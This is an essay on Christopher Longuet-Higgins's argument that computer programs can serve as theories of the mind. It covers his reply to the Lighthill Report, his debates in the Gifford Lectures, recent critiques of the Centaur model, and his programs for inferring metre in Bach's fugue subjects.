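# Christopher Longuet-Higgins on Artificial Intelligence as Theoretical Psychology, and His Book Mental Processes

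## Longuet-Higgins, the Lighthill Report and the scientific case for artificial intelligence

Christopher Longuet-Higgins (1923–2004) was a British scientist who made his name in theoretical chemistry and then turned to studying the mind with computers. He held that a scientist can write a theory of how people see, speak, remember or hear music as a program, exactly enough that running it exposes the theory's faults. He considered this the main scientific value of artificial intelligence (AI). He called AI at its best theoretical psychology, by analogy with the theoretical chemistry he had left. He made the case briefly in 1973, in a published reply to the Lighthill Report, a survey of AI that cost the field much of its British funding. In 1987 he collected his own work of this kind in a book, *Mental Processes: Studies in Cognitive Science*.

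As a chemist he worked on quantum chemistry and statistical mechanics, which explain the behaviour of molecules from the physics of their parts. He took the chair of theoretical chemistry at Cambridge in 1954 and built up arguably the best department of its kind in the world, according to the University of Edinburgh's obituary notice, *Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins*. In the 1960s his interest moved to how the brain stores and retrieves information. He and the Cambridge psychologist Richard Gregory looked for a university that would support such research, and in 1967 they went to Edinburgh to join Donald Michie. Michie, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, ran the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception there.

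The three did not stay together long. Jon Bushell, the Royal Society's archivist for modern records, describes a divided department. Gregory, who had been handling the chair's routine duties, left for Bristol in 1970. His colleagues then disagreed over who should take on the administration, and they competed for access to the computers. The university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into its own department. By 1973 he was giving his affiliation as the Theoretical Psychology Unit, and in 1974 he resigned and took his Royal Society research professorship to the University of Sussex, where he joined the experimental psychologists and stayed until he retired in 1988.

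### The report and its three categories

The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving more and more applications for AI work from engineering, mathematics and biology. Edinburgh was also pressing for an expensive American computer, the model that most researchers in the United States used. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked an outsider to review the field. This was James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician famous for his work on fluids, who spent about two months reading the literature and questioning people in the field.

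There is some doubt about how independent Lighthill's report was. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, concluded from Lighthill's papers that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Agar also traces the report's criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, complained that Flowers had commissioned the report on a personal basis after seeing a draft of the council's own policy review of computing, which had marked machine intelligence for more support. The private report, he said, then displaced the official review.

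Lighthill dated his survey July 1972. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), published the following April, contains the survey and four commentaries, by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, Longuet-Higgins and Michie.

Lighthill sorted the field by motive. Category A, advanced automation, was work on machines that would replace people at particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, assembling products or proving theorems. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system. It included models of particular brain regions, as well as models of vision, memory and language that researchers could compare with psychological data. Category B lay between A and C, and its letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used the word robot broadly, for any device or program that mimics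 some human functions without doing a useful job, so a program that played chess or talked about toy blocks could count as one.

Lighthill found respectable progress in A and C, though less than people had hoped for, and discouragement in B. The general obstacle, which he called the combinatorial explosion, was that as a program's stock of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows so fast that searching through them becomes hopeless. Programs escaped this only where their makers had supplied a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow domain, and Lighthill concluded that the intelligence in such cases was the makers' own. Since only B held A and C together, he took its failure to mean that AI was hardly a single subject. He expected it to split over the next twenty-five years, with automation moving closer to its industrial uses and brain modelling to psychology and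 neurobiology. Agar notes the irony that Michie himself, reporting to the same council on computing in 1964, had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them that he marked with a question mark.

### The comment of 1973

Longuet-Higgins's comment takes up three pages of the volume by Lighthill and colleagues. He begins by praising Lighthill, whose most valuable contribution, he writes, was to ask how anyone can justify the subject at all. He argues that we should ask whether the primary aim of any piece of work is technological or scientific. If it is technological, such as exploring the planets automatically or translating Chinese into English, we should ask whether it is realistic given present knowledge and whether it makes economic sense. If it is scientific, we should ask which science or sciences the work will enrich.

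Longuet-Higgins first applied these questions to the council's own review of computing, which Michie thought Lighthill had pushed aside. A panel had grouped several topics there under the name of machine intelligence, including computational logic, the analysis of real scenes and "the use of the robot as an analytical tool", because none seemed to require the study of human thought or perception. Longuet-Higgins doubted that computational logic or scene analysis would make progress without attention to how people think and perceive. He also objected that a purely negative test excludes very little, remarking that analytical geometry and analytical chemistry have at least as good a claim as the robot to be analytical tools.

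Longuet-Higgins thought technological projects should be judged like any other development work in automation, by what exactly they are meant to achieve, what material resources they need and how likely they are to succeed. On this side of the subject he accepted Lighthill's findings, which he called "shrewd and comprehensive", and Lighthill's scepticism about robots as a technological enterprise.

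Longuet-Higgins thought opinions differed on the scientific side. Lighthill had put all the AI work he considered scientifically promising into category C, and Longuet-Higgins welcomed him to the company of those who value the subject mainly for "the light it can throw upon human intellectual activity". But he objected to the category's name, "Central nervous system", which, taken with some of Lighthill's later remarks, suggested to him that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. He wrote that this was the only point on which he wanted to take issue.

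Longuet-Higgins conceded that anyone who models networks in the brain should respect its anatomy and physiology, just as an engineer would be foolish to speculate about a computer's circuits when he could open it up and look. But he argued that the circuits alone do not explain what a computer is doing, and that one must also ask about the logic of its system software and the meaning of the languages in which people program it. He thought the corresponding questions about human beings belonged to psychology, even if psychologists had seldom produced theories sophisticated enough to answer them. He made an exception for linguistics, and thought it perhaps no coincidence that AI's most impressive achievement so far was a working model of language comprehension. He did not name the program, but his description fits Terry Winograd's program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which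 conversed in English about blocks on a table and which Lighthill and Sutherland both discussed at length.

The charge against Lighthill is only partly fair. He had defined category C to include psychology, had said that psychology was the chief beneficiary of the work, and had admired Winograd's program mostly for what it suggested about human language. But he also described models of language and reasoning as "inevitably remote from the hard facts of neurobiological observation", though he wanted them in close contact with psychological experiments, and he warned that software, however ingenious, might never reproduce the brain's capacity to organise itself. The difference is one of emphasis, but it would matter a good deal to a committee choosing between a model of the cerebellum and a program that parses sentences.

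Longuet-Higgins firmly preferred expressing abstract theories of our cognitive faculties as programs to building mathematical models of the brain, and he predicted that such programs would be the most valuable work in AI for some time to come. He cited the vitality of current work on language and vision, and psychologists' growing dissatisfaction with the theory that human behaviour is a set of responses to stimuli. His view rested on his conviction that only a program could express an adequate theory of cognition and expose its defects at once.

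He could then answer his own question about which sciences would gain. They were "the cognitive sciences", all those directly relevant to human thought and perception, and he arranged them in four groups:

- mathematical, with formal logic, the theory of programs and programming languages, and the theory of classification and of complex data structures;
- linguistic, with semantics, syntax, phonology and phonetics;
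- psychological, with the psychology of vision, hearing and touch;
- physiological, with the physiology of the senses and the detailed study of the organs of the brain.

Perhaps, he added, "cognitive science" in the singular would be better, since in the end nobody could view any of these subjects in isolation. The University of Edinburgh and the catalogue note on his archive, AIM25's *Longuet-Higgins, Christopher (1923-2004)*, both credit him with coining the term in this paper. His scheme includes physiology, so his preference for software did not exclude the brain. It omits artificial intelligence, which he treats as a source of ideas for the four groups rather than a science alongside them.

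Near the end he turned to Sutherland, who had proposed that the B of category B should stand for basic research. Sutherland gave this research its own aim, which was to investigate the possible mechanisms of intelligent behaviour and find the principles behind them. Researchers need not worry whether a mechanism is economical or whether any organism uses it. Sutherland argued that categories A and C depended on B for their concepts and trained people. Longuet-Higgins wrote that he sympathised with this reinstatement of B. He was not arguing for bridges as such, but he saw a place for work on general problems that keep recurring across cognitive science. His examples were a mathematician finding a theorem, a master planning a game of chess, and somebody seeing a landscape with three cows and a cottage, following a voice at a cocktail party, or reading an aunt's handwriting. He thought that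 all of these people seem to bring a wide range of knowledge and experience together "in a flash".

This is narrower than what Sutherland was defending. Sutherland wanted to study any mechanism that could produce intelligence, human or not. Every example Longuet-Higgins gives is something people do, and the general problems he had in mind were problems for the science of human thought.

### Whose side he took

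Parts of the comment support reading it as a defence of AI. Longuet-Higgins writes of the field's "obvious vitality", claims that it sets new standards of precision for psychology, and predicts that valuable work will come of it. He also defends category B, and Sutherland had called Lighthill's condemnation of that category the crux of the whole report. But he does not ask for money or machines, says nothing in support of the robot that Michie's group was building at his own university, and makes fun of the official document most favourable to machine intelligence.

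Bushell, writing in 2025, takes the opposite view, arguing that Longuet-Higgins was "firmly on Lighthill's side" and regarded AI as a tool for understanding the brain, with little worth as a line of research in itself. Longuet-Higgins's opening compliments support this reading, as does his statement that he disagreed with Lighthill on only one point. But the account is too simple. The one disagreement Longuet-Higgins stated was that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain and too little to the mind's software, so Bushell is wrong to say "the brain". Longuet-Higgins also sympathised with reinstating category B, so he disagreed with Lighthill on a second, arguably larger, point that he did not count.

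Needham sided with Lighthill more clearly than Longuet-Higgins did. In his contribution to Lighthill and colleagues, Needham says that he basically agrees with Lighthill's conclusions, denies that side effects can justify category B, and calls "artificial intelligence" a rather pernicious label that people might do well to forget. Longuet-Higgins wrote nothing so dismissive. He agreed with Lighthill about technology and about what makes the science worth doing, but leaned towards Sutherland on whether there are general problems to study. If one has to place him, he was closer to Lighthill than to Michie.

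Michie defended the field without such reservations. He wrote that without A and C, what remains is "Intelligence Theory", the attempt to systematise the design principles of intelligent systems wherever they are found. He saw robots as test equipment for this theory and compared them to wind tunnels. The science of aerodynamics, he argued, is the true bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight, not the building of wind tunnels. He admitted that the equivalent science of intelligence was primitive, but said it already included theorems about guided search and methods for cutting down the tree of possibilities that a program has to examine. He wanted the council to judge researchers by their contributions to computer programming. He also quoted with approval the panel report that Longuet-Higgins had mocked.

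John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of the founders of the field, took a position close to Michie's. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he objected that Lighthill's three categories left out what should be the main scientific activity of AI, the study of information and problem solving independently both of applications and of how animals or humans do it. He argued that the method depends more on the problem than on the solver; chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". Longuet-Higgins offers no argument against this, though he criticizes the council's review for promising general principles and then mentioning none. The two positions are compatible up to a point. If a problem can be solved in only one way, we can learn something about people from a program that solves it. Where several methods would work, however, the study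 McCarthy proposed would be complete once it had described them, while Longuet-Higgins would still want to know which one people use.

Bushell thinks that Longuet-Higgins's failure to defend the department in his comment cannot have helped his relations with Michie and probably hastened his move to Sussex. This is an inference, and the quarrels over administration and computers were older than the report. Agar records Lighthill's later claim that difficulties at Edinburgh had driven out both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. By 1990 Michie bore no visible grudge. Looking back on those years at Edinburgh, he praised the Theoretical Psychology Unit for "laying foundations of the highest quality" for cognitive science there and at Sussex, and blamed Lighthill for a "shotgun divorce" between the students of cognition and the engineers. In 1973, though, Michie himself had proposed that separate boards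 of the council should fund the two groups.

### Remarks on danger

Longuet-Higgins wrote little about harm from machines. His 1973 comment ends with a single sentence on the subject. He says that advanced automation may go its own way regardless of cognitive science, but fears that the spin-off is then "more than likely to inflict multiple injuries on human society". He does not say what the injuries would be, or how cognitive science would prevent them. He is writing there about automation whose makers ignore how people think and perceive, and does not mention machines that outwit their makers or escape control.

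Longuet-Higgins (1988) came closer to that idea fifteen years later in *Mental Processes*, a London Review of Books essay with the same main title as his book. He wrote that the computer, something of a joke twenty years before, had become a threat to economic stability, the balance of terror and even human dignity. He asked whether the "Ultra-Intelligent Machine", "contemptuously indifferent to human fate", was about to displace us, or whether the Frankenstein image came from an inflamed imagination that realism and clear thought could cure. He used the question to open his review of *The Computer and the Mind*, an introduction to cognitive science by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, and never answered it. Later in the essay he observed that vision research had moved fast partly because machines that can see where they are going are militarily important, and that even an unintelligent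 robot is much harder to design than it looks. He drew no conclusion about danger from either remark.

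## Why a computer program can be a theory of the mind

In his comment on Lighthill, Longuet-Higgins preferred programs to mathematical models of the brain but took most of his reasons for granted. He had set them out earlier in a public lecture at Edinburgh, *The Failure of Reductionism*. The lecture was part of the 1971–72 Gifford Lectures, a long-running Scottish series on natural theology, and appeared in the 1972 book *The Nature of Mind*. The university usually invited one speaker, but according to the lectures' *Preface*, this time it invited four: Longuet-Higgins, the biologist C. H. Waddington, and the philosophers Anthony Kenny and John Lucas, with Lucas standing in for theology. One gave a prepared talk, another who had studied it in advance opened the discussion, and the other two joined in without having seen the full text.

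### Against reductionism

Reductionism is the view that each science can ultimately be replaced by a more basic one. In what he admitted was satire, Longuet-Higgins described where this leads: chemistry is really physics, biology is really chemistry, the study of the brain is really molecular biology, psychology is really the study of the brain, and so on up to history, where "the trail becomes indistinct". But he granted the reductionist a good deal. He accepted that no claim about matter can contradict physics, so if anyone is clairvoyant, modern physics is wrong. He also refused to use quantum uncertainty to defend free will, because if nothing earlier can explain which way an electron jumps, a person's choice can't explain it either.

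His first counterexample came from chemistry. Quantum mechanics explains all of chemistry in principle. Suppose a chemist asks a physicist who is an expert in it to explain electrocyclic reactions, which Longuet-Higgins had worked on himself. The physicist will first ask, "What are electrocyclic reactions?" The physicist has to learn the chemist's concepts and think like a chemist for a while before anyone can see which principles of physics are relevant.

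He found another example in physics. Nineteenth-century physicists could not describe in purely mechanical terms how heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. They needed the concepts of temperature and entropy, which, like disorder, make sense only when most of the particles' individual motions are unknown. The laws of mechanics are also the same in both directions of time, and they do not rule out hot bodies getting hotter. Longuet-Higgins concluded that the laws of a higher science can agree with those of a lower one without following from them.

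This example proves less about psychology than the chemical one does. Physicists can explain heat by the motion of particles if they add assumptions about how probable the different states of motion are. A reductionist could accept this and ask for the same treatment of the mind, with neurons in place of particles. The electrocyclic reactions are a harder case for the reductionist, because a physicist does not know what to explain until a chemist has described the reactions.

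Longuet-Higgins thought that even a complete map of the nervous system would not tell neurophysiologists how the brain works until somebody told them, in non-physiological terms, what "works" means. If we define mental activity as a pattern of firing neurons, we can no longer use the firing of neurons to explain it.

Longuet-Higgins did not expect to get the missing description from behaviourism, the school of psychology that admits only measurable stimuli and responses as evidence. In his portrayal, behaviourists treat a person as a black box and look for a function linking inputs to outputs. He thought this was so difficult that they were tempted to cheat, either by asking the person to explain his responses or by opening the box and becoming neurophysiologists. Longuet-Higgins had more hope of logic, which studies inference, and of linguistics, where Noam Chomsky had compared the grammatical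 sentences of a language to the theorems of a logical system. But he thought of the mind as a pattern of processes, too fast for us to reflect on as we carry them out. His example was A. C. Aitken, an Edinburgh mathematician and prodigious mental calculator, who could recount in moderate detail how he had found the cube root of a nine-figure number, though the account took far longer than the calculation.

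### The unknown computer

Longuet-Higgins then asked his audience to imagine a physicist and a neurophysiologist examining a computer for the first time. The physicist finds a large number of magnetic memory elements and probably loses interest. The neurophysiologist traces the wires, draws an anatomical map, and notes that sharp pulses travel about and set off the attached equipment at irregular intervals. Neither really understands what is happening until someone explains programs and programming languages. Longuet-Higgins concluded that psychologists must describe mental processes in terms at least as abstract as those we use for software, and that they should state their theories as algorithms. An algorithm is a precisely ordered set of instructions that turns an input into an output.

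In *Conclusions*, the last session of the series, Longuet-Higgins gave the everyday example of filling a bucket with stones. A person asks whether the bucket is full. If it is, they stop; if not, they put in another stone and ask again. A programmer can write this procedure in a programming language and run it to see whether it works. Longuet-Higgins explained that this was why he had brought computers into the discussion. He likened people to machines only up to a point. People can think without anyone programming them at the time, and he called his own comparison of mind and brain to software and hardware "rather facile".

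During the discussion of his lecture, Longuet-Higgins distinguished three questions about any computation: what its logic is, how the computer interprets the programming language, and how the machine physically works, for instance whether it has solid-state circuits. These questions concern different levels of description. An answer at one level does not replace an answer at another, but the answers have to fit together. He said he would be "talking rubbish" if his theory of how a machine carries out a computation did not fit its physical structure.

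The vision scientist David Marr later made a similar scheme famous in his book *Vision* (1982). charlesreid1's *The Computer and the Mind*, a page of notes on Johnson-Laird's introduction to cognitive science, lists Marr's levels as theories of what the system computes, how it does so, and the underlying neurophysiology. The notes also record Marr's remark that studying only nerve cells to understand vision is like studying only feathers to understand how birds fly. The two schemes match exactly only at the lowest level, neurophysiology. Marr separated the task from the algorithm that performs it, while Longuet-Higgins's "logic of the computation" seems to cover both. Longuet-Higgins's question about interpreting the language has no counterpart in Marr's list.

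Longuet-Higgins still thought the brain mattered. In *The Frontiers of Psychology*, part of the following year's series, he said that psychological questions must be posed in psychological terms, but that only physiology can answer questions about the mechanism of thought or perception. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier lecture if an algorithm counts as a mechanism. Presumably he meant that the psychologist should find the algorithm and the physiologist should find out how nerve cells carry it out.

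### What running the program adds

Longuet-Higgins wanted working programs rather than algorithms on paper. In his contribution to Lighthill and colleagues, he argued that programs were so far the only way to express an adequate theory of cognition, and that running a program would immediately reveal the theory's defects. He had in mind theories of how people represent and use their knowledge, which he considered a central problem of cognitive psychology.

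Turning a theory into a program can expose its defects. A psychologist may write that a listener works out the grammar of a sentence and then looks up the meanings of its words. This doesn't explain how the listener decides whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution. A programmer would have to find a rule for that decision, or the program could choose the wrong meaning.

The claim that only programs could be adequate theories of the mind is weaker. Sutherland supported it in the same volume, calling most of the previous twenty years' mathematical modelling in psychology "singularly useless" because the formalisms missed what matters about intelligent behaviour. But he excepted some uses of control theory and of signal detection theory, which describes how people detect faint signals in noise. So mathematics had produced some useful theories of parts of human performance,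 though not of how people use knowledge.

In 1981 Longuet-Higgins named his programme in the title of a short article for the journal *Cognition*, "Artificial Intelligence: A New Theoretical Psychology?" *Artificial intelligence as "theoretical psychology"* (2004), an editorial in *Cognitive Processing*, still used that name to describe his contribution in the year he died. He was also applying the method to language in 1981, when he argued in *Procedural theories of linguistic performance* for models of the procedures by which people produce and perceive speech.

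Some psychologists wanted better theories but did not look to programs for them. In *Will cognition survive*, an essay in the same volume of *Cognition*, Morton (1981) argued that progress depended more on how psychologists develop theories than on their experimental methods. Without better notions of the mind's mechanisms, he wrote, they could not begin to understand their data. Morton had adopted the conventions of information-processing models, which psychologists usually draw as boxes joined by arrows. In his 1988 London Review of Books essay, Longuet-Higgins complained that the vast majority of psychologists preferred "elegant phraseology and box diagrams" to rigorous computational theories. He wrote that rigorous theories are "as easy to demolish as they are difficult to construct", while the imprecision of ordinary language offers some security.

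Longuet-Higgins thought it a merit in a theory to be easy to demolish. Chomsky had required a grammar to specify its rules so explicitly that nobody needs intuition or guesswork to determine which sentences they allow, and Longuet-Higgins turned this into advice: "If you think your linguistic theory is watertight, try programming it." The output would be sense or nonsense, depending on the quality of the theory. But he added that we should be able to model mental processes on a computer only "up to a point".

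### Objections from the other lecturers

Kenny said he agreed with ninety-five per cent of the lecture, but he defended the behaviourists' distrust of testimony. He argued that Einstein's thoughts were great, and were thoughts at all, because other people could understand, criticise and use the answers once he had expressed them in symbols, not because of the imagery he reported having while he worked. Kenny wanted to study the expression itself, and he rejected the idea that it was merely the visible effect of some hidden process. Longuet-Higgins replied that universities teach people to think by describing thought processes as best they can. He granted that people can be terribly misled about their own minds, but he did not want to disregard any clue. He could have added that a program makes testimony safer to use, because a researcher can treat a report like Aitken's as a first guess at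 the algorithm and then compare the program with what the person does.

Kenny also objected to the idea that computers do arithmetic. He said they do it better than we can only in the sense that clocks tell the time better than we can. In another sense, clocks cannot tell the time at all, because they cannot know it; we use them to tell the time. Longuet-Higgins said he would be ashamed to spoil the point, and let it stand. It does not undermine his position, because a program that serves as a theory of how people calculate has to get the steps right but need not understand numbers, just as a chemist's equation can describe a reaction without undergoing one. When he opened the next year's series, in *The Frontiers of Psychology*, he summed up his position by saying that, even if computers can't think, "at least you and I can compute".

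Kenny pressed the point further in the closing session, saying that if the bucket program makes a decision each time it checks the bucket, so does a leaf that the wind blows one way and then the other. Longuet-Higgins answered that nobody would speak of decisions when describing a computer as hardware changing its state, but that the same is true of a brain. The question, he said, was which description helps us to understand the thing, and talk of decisions does not help with the leaf. He agreed with Lucas that people give reasons for their decisions. He and his colleague Stephen Isard were writing a noughts and crosses program that could answer a question about its move with "Because if I had not you could have won". He called the program's reasons primitive because the programmer still set its higher goals.

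Lucas agreed with the lecture's conclusions but could not accept the arguments for them. He asked whether someone who knows all about the oxygen supply must surely know all about respiration too. He thought that nobody had properly answered the reductionist on this, and he began an answer himself by saying that a biologist does not need to know where each molecule of oxygen is, because for biological purposes one molecule is as good as another. Longuet-Higgins said that he could not deal with the point in a moment, and moved on. Yet the point fits his position well, because the bucket routine stays the same whether a person or a machine carries it out, so we cannot learn which routine a machine is following from a list of its parts.

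Waddington was more sympathetic to reductionism. He thought it went wrong only when people assumed they already knew everything about physical entities. As a student he had learned that atoms were joined by bonds like little hooks, but chemists had since revised that picture, which did not allow for the folding of large proteins. He said that we may have to describe mental phenomena in non-physical terms, but that we should still look for physical explanations, or we risk inventing ones that will never fit into the rest of science. Longuet-Higgins answered that the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, had survived so much testing that there was no point in tampering with it. If a concept in protein chemistry needed revising, he argued, that only showed that chemical concepts differ from physical ones.

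This does not answer Waddington's best point, which was about the brain. He observed that the brain has many more cells than the dictionary has words, so each mental event might have involved only one cell or a handful. In fact, he said, each involves millions of interacting cells, and this tells us something about what kind of thing we mean by an algorithm. Longuet-Higgins responded by setting out his three questions about a computation. With them he conceded that facts about the hardware can rule out a theory, but he did not explain how such facts might suggest a better one.

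Lucas challenged Longuet-Higgins again in the second year. In Kenny, Waddington and colleagues' *Questions and Answers*, he pointed out that even in mathematics there are problems no algorithm can solve, and asked whether Longuet-Higgins believed that every rational procedure must be algorithmic. Longuet-Higgins replied that he could form no coherent concept of reason except in terms that made clear how one thought follows another. On determinism, he argued that if some of our actions were random, nobody could explain them, including Lucas. He added that if Lucas could say that a man wanted chocolate more than toffee, there was a corresponding algorithmic statement of what went through the man's mind. This is a fair reply about chance, but it does not resolve Lucas's question about mathematics.

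### Whether people do it that way

The most serious objection, which none of the three raised, is that a program can run and give the right answers without working as people do. Johnson-Laird explained why in a passage that charlesreid1 quotes: there are infinitely many programs for any task a computer can do, so observing how people perform can never rule out every theory except the correct one. He still wanted theories of the mind to take the form of programs, because a theory that works as a program may be false but is at least coherent.

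Adding 47 and 38 shows the difficulty. One program works in columns, as children learn to at school. It adds seven and eight to get fifteen, writes five and carries one. Another starts at 47 and counts up 38 steps. Both get 85, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. As theories of how a person adds, they predict different mistakes and delays. Someone who adds in columns will sometimes forget to carry and get 75, and should be slower when there is more carrying to do. Someone who counts will sometimes be out by one, and should take longer over 47 plus 38 than over 47 plus 12.

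Sutherland had already demanded evidence of this kind in his commentary for Lighthill and colleagues. He wrote that organisms often behave irrationally and unintelligently, and that researchers who do not try to reproduce their limitations and errors are not truly modelling them. His example was short-term memory, which holds only about seven chunks of information. A chunk can be of any complexity if the brain has already built a structure for it. Sutherland thought that someone studying intelligence in general could ignore this limit as an accident of the human brain, but that a psychologist could not. Lighthill agreed with him on this point, and urged modellers to use data on reaction times and on the types of errors people make.

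The "direct and immediate test" that Longuet-Higgins said programs offered combines three tests. The first is whether the program runs, which would show that the theory has no missing steps. The second is whether it also gives the right output, which would show that the theory is sufficient for the task, at least in the cases anyone has tried. Bundy (1990), in *What kind of field is AI*, complained that a typical program worked on the example in the thesis but simulated "total aphasia or death" on other examples. The third test is whether the program makes the same mistakes as people and slows down where they do. Bundy called this sort of comparison the acid test for cognitive science, where a model should show all and only the behaviour that researchers have observed in humans or animals.

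Running a theory immediately exposes its defects on the first test and, if the researcher chooses good examples, on the second, but the third requires experiments on people. Longuet-Higgins knew that mistakes can reveal a lot. In *The Frontiers of Psychology* he recalled that when Britain switched to decimal currency, many people had trouble believing that the florin, a two-shilling coin, was worth ten new pence and not twenty. He was fairly sure he had made this mistake because the symbol for two shillings looked like the symbol for twenty, and he stopped making it once he had spotted the "bug". A program that always valued the coin correctly would be a worse theory of him than one that made the same mistake for the same reason. But neither the 1971–72 lecture nor the 1973 comment requires a program to fail where people fail. Even a program that passed all three tests would have rivals,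 and physiology might help to decide between them.

### Prediction without a theory

The question has come back with models whose rules nobody writes by hand. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented one called Centaur in the journal *Nature*. They further trained a large language model made by Meta on written records of 160 psychological experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur outperformed psychologists' specialised models at predicting the choices of people it had not been trained on. It therefore passes part of the third test, since it predicts both people's good choices and their bad ones. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who called Centaur "a model without a theory", then tested whether it had human limits. People can usually recall about seven digits, but Centaur recalled 256. They could also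 prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. Centaur thus failed to meet Sutherland's demand on the same example he had used.

Giving Centaur a human memory span would not make it a theory in Longuet-Higgins's sense. He wanted the program to state the theory, so that a psychologist could read the steps and find the faulty one, whereas what Centaur has learned about people is spread over billions of numbers. One way round this, which its makers have demonstrated, is to compare Centaur's predictions with those of a short, readable model of one decision task and use the differences to improve the readable model. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues were more sceptical in their 2024 paper "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science". They offered a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable in general, and warned against taking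 trained systems for models of the mind. We can conclude little about any particular model from such a general result. But they also argued that cognitive scientists should use the ideas and methods of AI to build and check explicit theories. That argument does not depend on the proof, and it is close to what Longuet-Higgins had recommended.

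## The book Mental Processes and its programs for music and language

*Mental Processes* was the first volume of Explorations in Cognitive Science, a series that the philosopher of AI Margaret Boden edited for MIT Press and the British Psychological Society. It has 424 pages and 31 papers, all but one of them previously published, according to Matheus's review in *The Scientist*, *The Master Program of the Human Mind*. Longuet-Higgins divided the book into five parts: Generalities, Music, Language, Vision and Memory. The general argument is in Generalities, which deals with the philosophical questions behind the new science, and in the reprinted comment on the Lighthill Report. The other parts contain the programs and models.

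One of the music papers, from 1979, opens with someone trying to read a pianola roll by eye. They cannot tell whether the music has three or four beats in the bar, or which note it starts on. They buy the roll, play it at home, and recognise "Colonel Bogey" within seconds. The holes in the paper encode everything the ear receives, so the listener must be doing something with the notes that the reader cannot do.

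### Recovering Bach's metre

In their 1971 Edinburgh paper *On Interpreting Bach*, Longuet-Higgins and Steedman tried to write rules for some of what a listener does. They chose the 48 fugue subjects of J. S. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, two books that each contain a prelude and fugue in every major and minor key. A fugue's subject is its opening melody, which one part plays alone. The programs received only the length of each note and the piano key that sounded it, as if from a "dead-pan" performance with no stresses or changes of speed. From these, they had to work out the metre and the musical key, as a musician does when taking dictation. A student who wrote down the National Anthem with the right note lengths and piano keys, but in the wrong metre and musical key, "would get very low marks for dictation".

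The two men were modelling how a listener understands music rather than how a composer writes it. They decided against a grammar that would generate fugue subjects, as Chomsky's grammars generate sentences, because writing one would require musical insights as deep as Bach's and more explicit. For these pieces, they wrote, the attempt would be "a monstrous impertinence". They half apologised for publishing in a volume on machine intelligence, since in their programs they were only expressing their provisional views on how an educated musician makes sense of a melody.

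Both programs rely on an assumption called the rule of congruence. A note is congruent if it fits the underlying key or metre, so a note outside the key or an accent off the beat is not congruent. Under the rule, until a melody has established its key or metre, every note will fit it, unless the note could not fit any key or metre at all. Composers may break the pattern only once the listener can recognise the break. A program can therefore rely on early notes more than late ones.

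Metre is a hierarchy of units of time. In common time, a bar divides into two half notes, each half note into two quarter notes, and so on down to eighths and sixteenths. The metrical program builds this hierarchy from the bottom up. It usually takes the length of the first note as its unit, then groups units into larger ones by twos, threes, or products of these, such as four and six. It never returns to a shorter unit or adopts one that cuts across the current one. If a note begins at the start of a unit and lasts for two or three units, the program doubles or triples the unit.

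These rules are not enough for Fugue 2 of Book I, in C minor. Late in the subject there is a quarter note that starts halfway through a beat, and a program that took it as the start of a new unit would put the beats in the wrong places. No musician makes this mistake. Longuet-Higgins and Steedman thought the reason was a rhythmic figure earlier in the melody, which they called a dactyl after the foot in poetry: a note followed by two equal shorter notes, and then by another longer one. When a dactyl begins on a unit, the program enlarges the unit to hold its first three notes. The analysis then goes as follows:

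1. Note 1 is a sixteenth and sets the unit. Note 2 fits it.
2. Note 3 is an eighth, which lasts two units, so the unit becomes an eighth. Note 4 fits it.
3. Notes 5, 6 and 7 are an eighth and two sixteenths, and a longer note follows. They form a dactyl, so the unit becomes a quarter note.
4. Notes 10, 11 and 12 form another dactyl, which exactly fills a unit. Between the two dactyls, and after the second, there is a unit that no single note or dactyl fills. The program takes the two dactyls as accents, two quarter notes apart, and makes the unit a half note.
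5. Notes 14, 15 and 16 form a dactyl too, but it starts in the middle of a quarter-note unit, so the program ignores it. The long note that comes next also starts off the beat and changes nothing.

The program's answer, a half note, is half of Bach's bar. Like most of the results, it is correct but incomplete. In 31 of the 48 subjects the program found a correct unit shorter than the bar. It found exactly Bach's bar in two, and grouped whole bars together in three, one of which the two men called a fluke. In six subjects all the notes were the same length, so the program could do nothing. It made mistakes in the remaining six, all in Book II.

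Longuet-Higgins and Steedman thought a musician would probably go wrong too in Fugues 8, 14 and 19, where the rhythm departs from the metre before the metre is clear. They thought Bach plainly meant to mislead the listener there. A musician might also misplace the accents in Fugue 22, as the program did. The other two mistakes showed what the program lacked. It ignored pitch, which would probably have kept a musician from going wrong in Fugue 6. In Fugue 11 it counted short rests as part of the rhythm, where a musician would see only an instruction to play the notes before them crisply.

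The score of 42 subjects without a mistake is less impressive than it looks, because the two men wrote the rules using these same subjects. Fugue 14 of Book I contains a dactyl five quarter notes long, but the program may not group units in fives, so they added a rule that subtracts the two short notes from the long one in such cases. This gives the correct result of three quarter notes (four minus one), but they cited no other subject that needs the rule. They expected most of their rules to work for other composers, but said that this remained to be seen.

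### One piano key, two notes

The harmonic program has a different problem, which is that the piano has fewer keys than music has notes. Longuet-Higgins had worked out a way to represent this in 1962, while he was still a chemist. He built the relations between notes from three intervals: the octave, the perfect fifth (C up to G) and the major third (C up to E). If we treat notes an octave apart as the same, the notes lie on a flat grid, where a step to the right is a fifth and a step up is a major third. The key of C major is then a compact block:

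```
A  E  B
F  C  G  D
```

All the other major keys have blocks of the same shape elsewhere on the grid, and the minor keys share a different shape. *Artificial intelligence and musical cognition* (1994) later described these intervals as a mathematical group, meaning that any two combine to make another interval and each can be undone.

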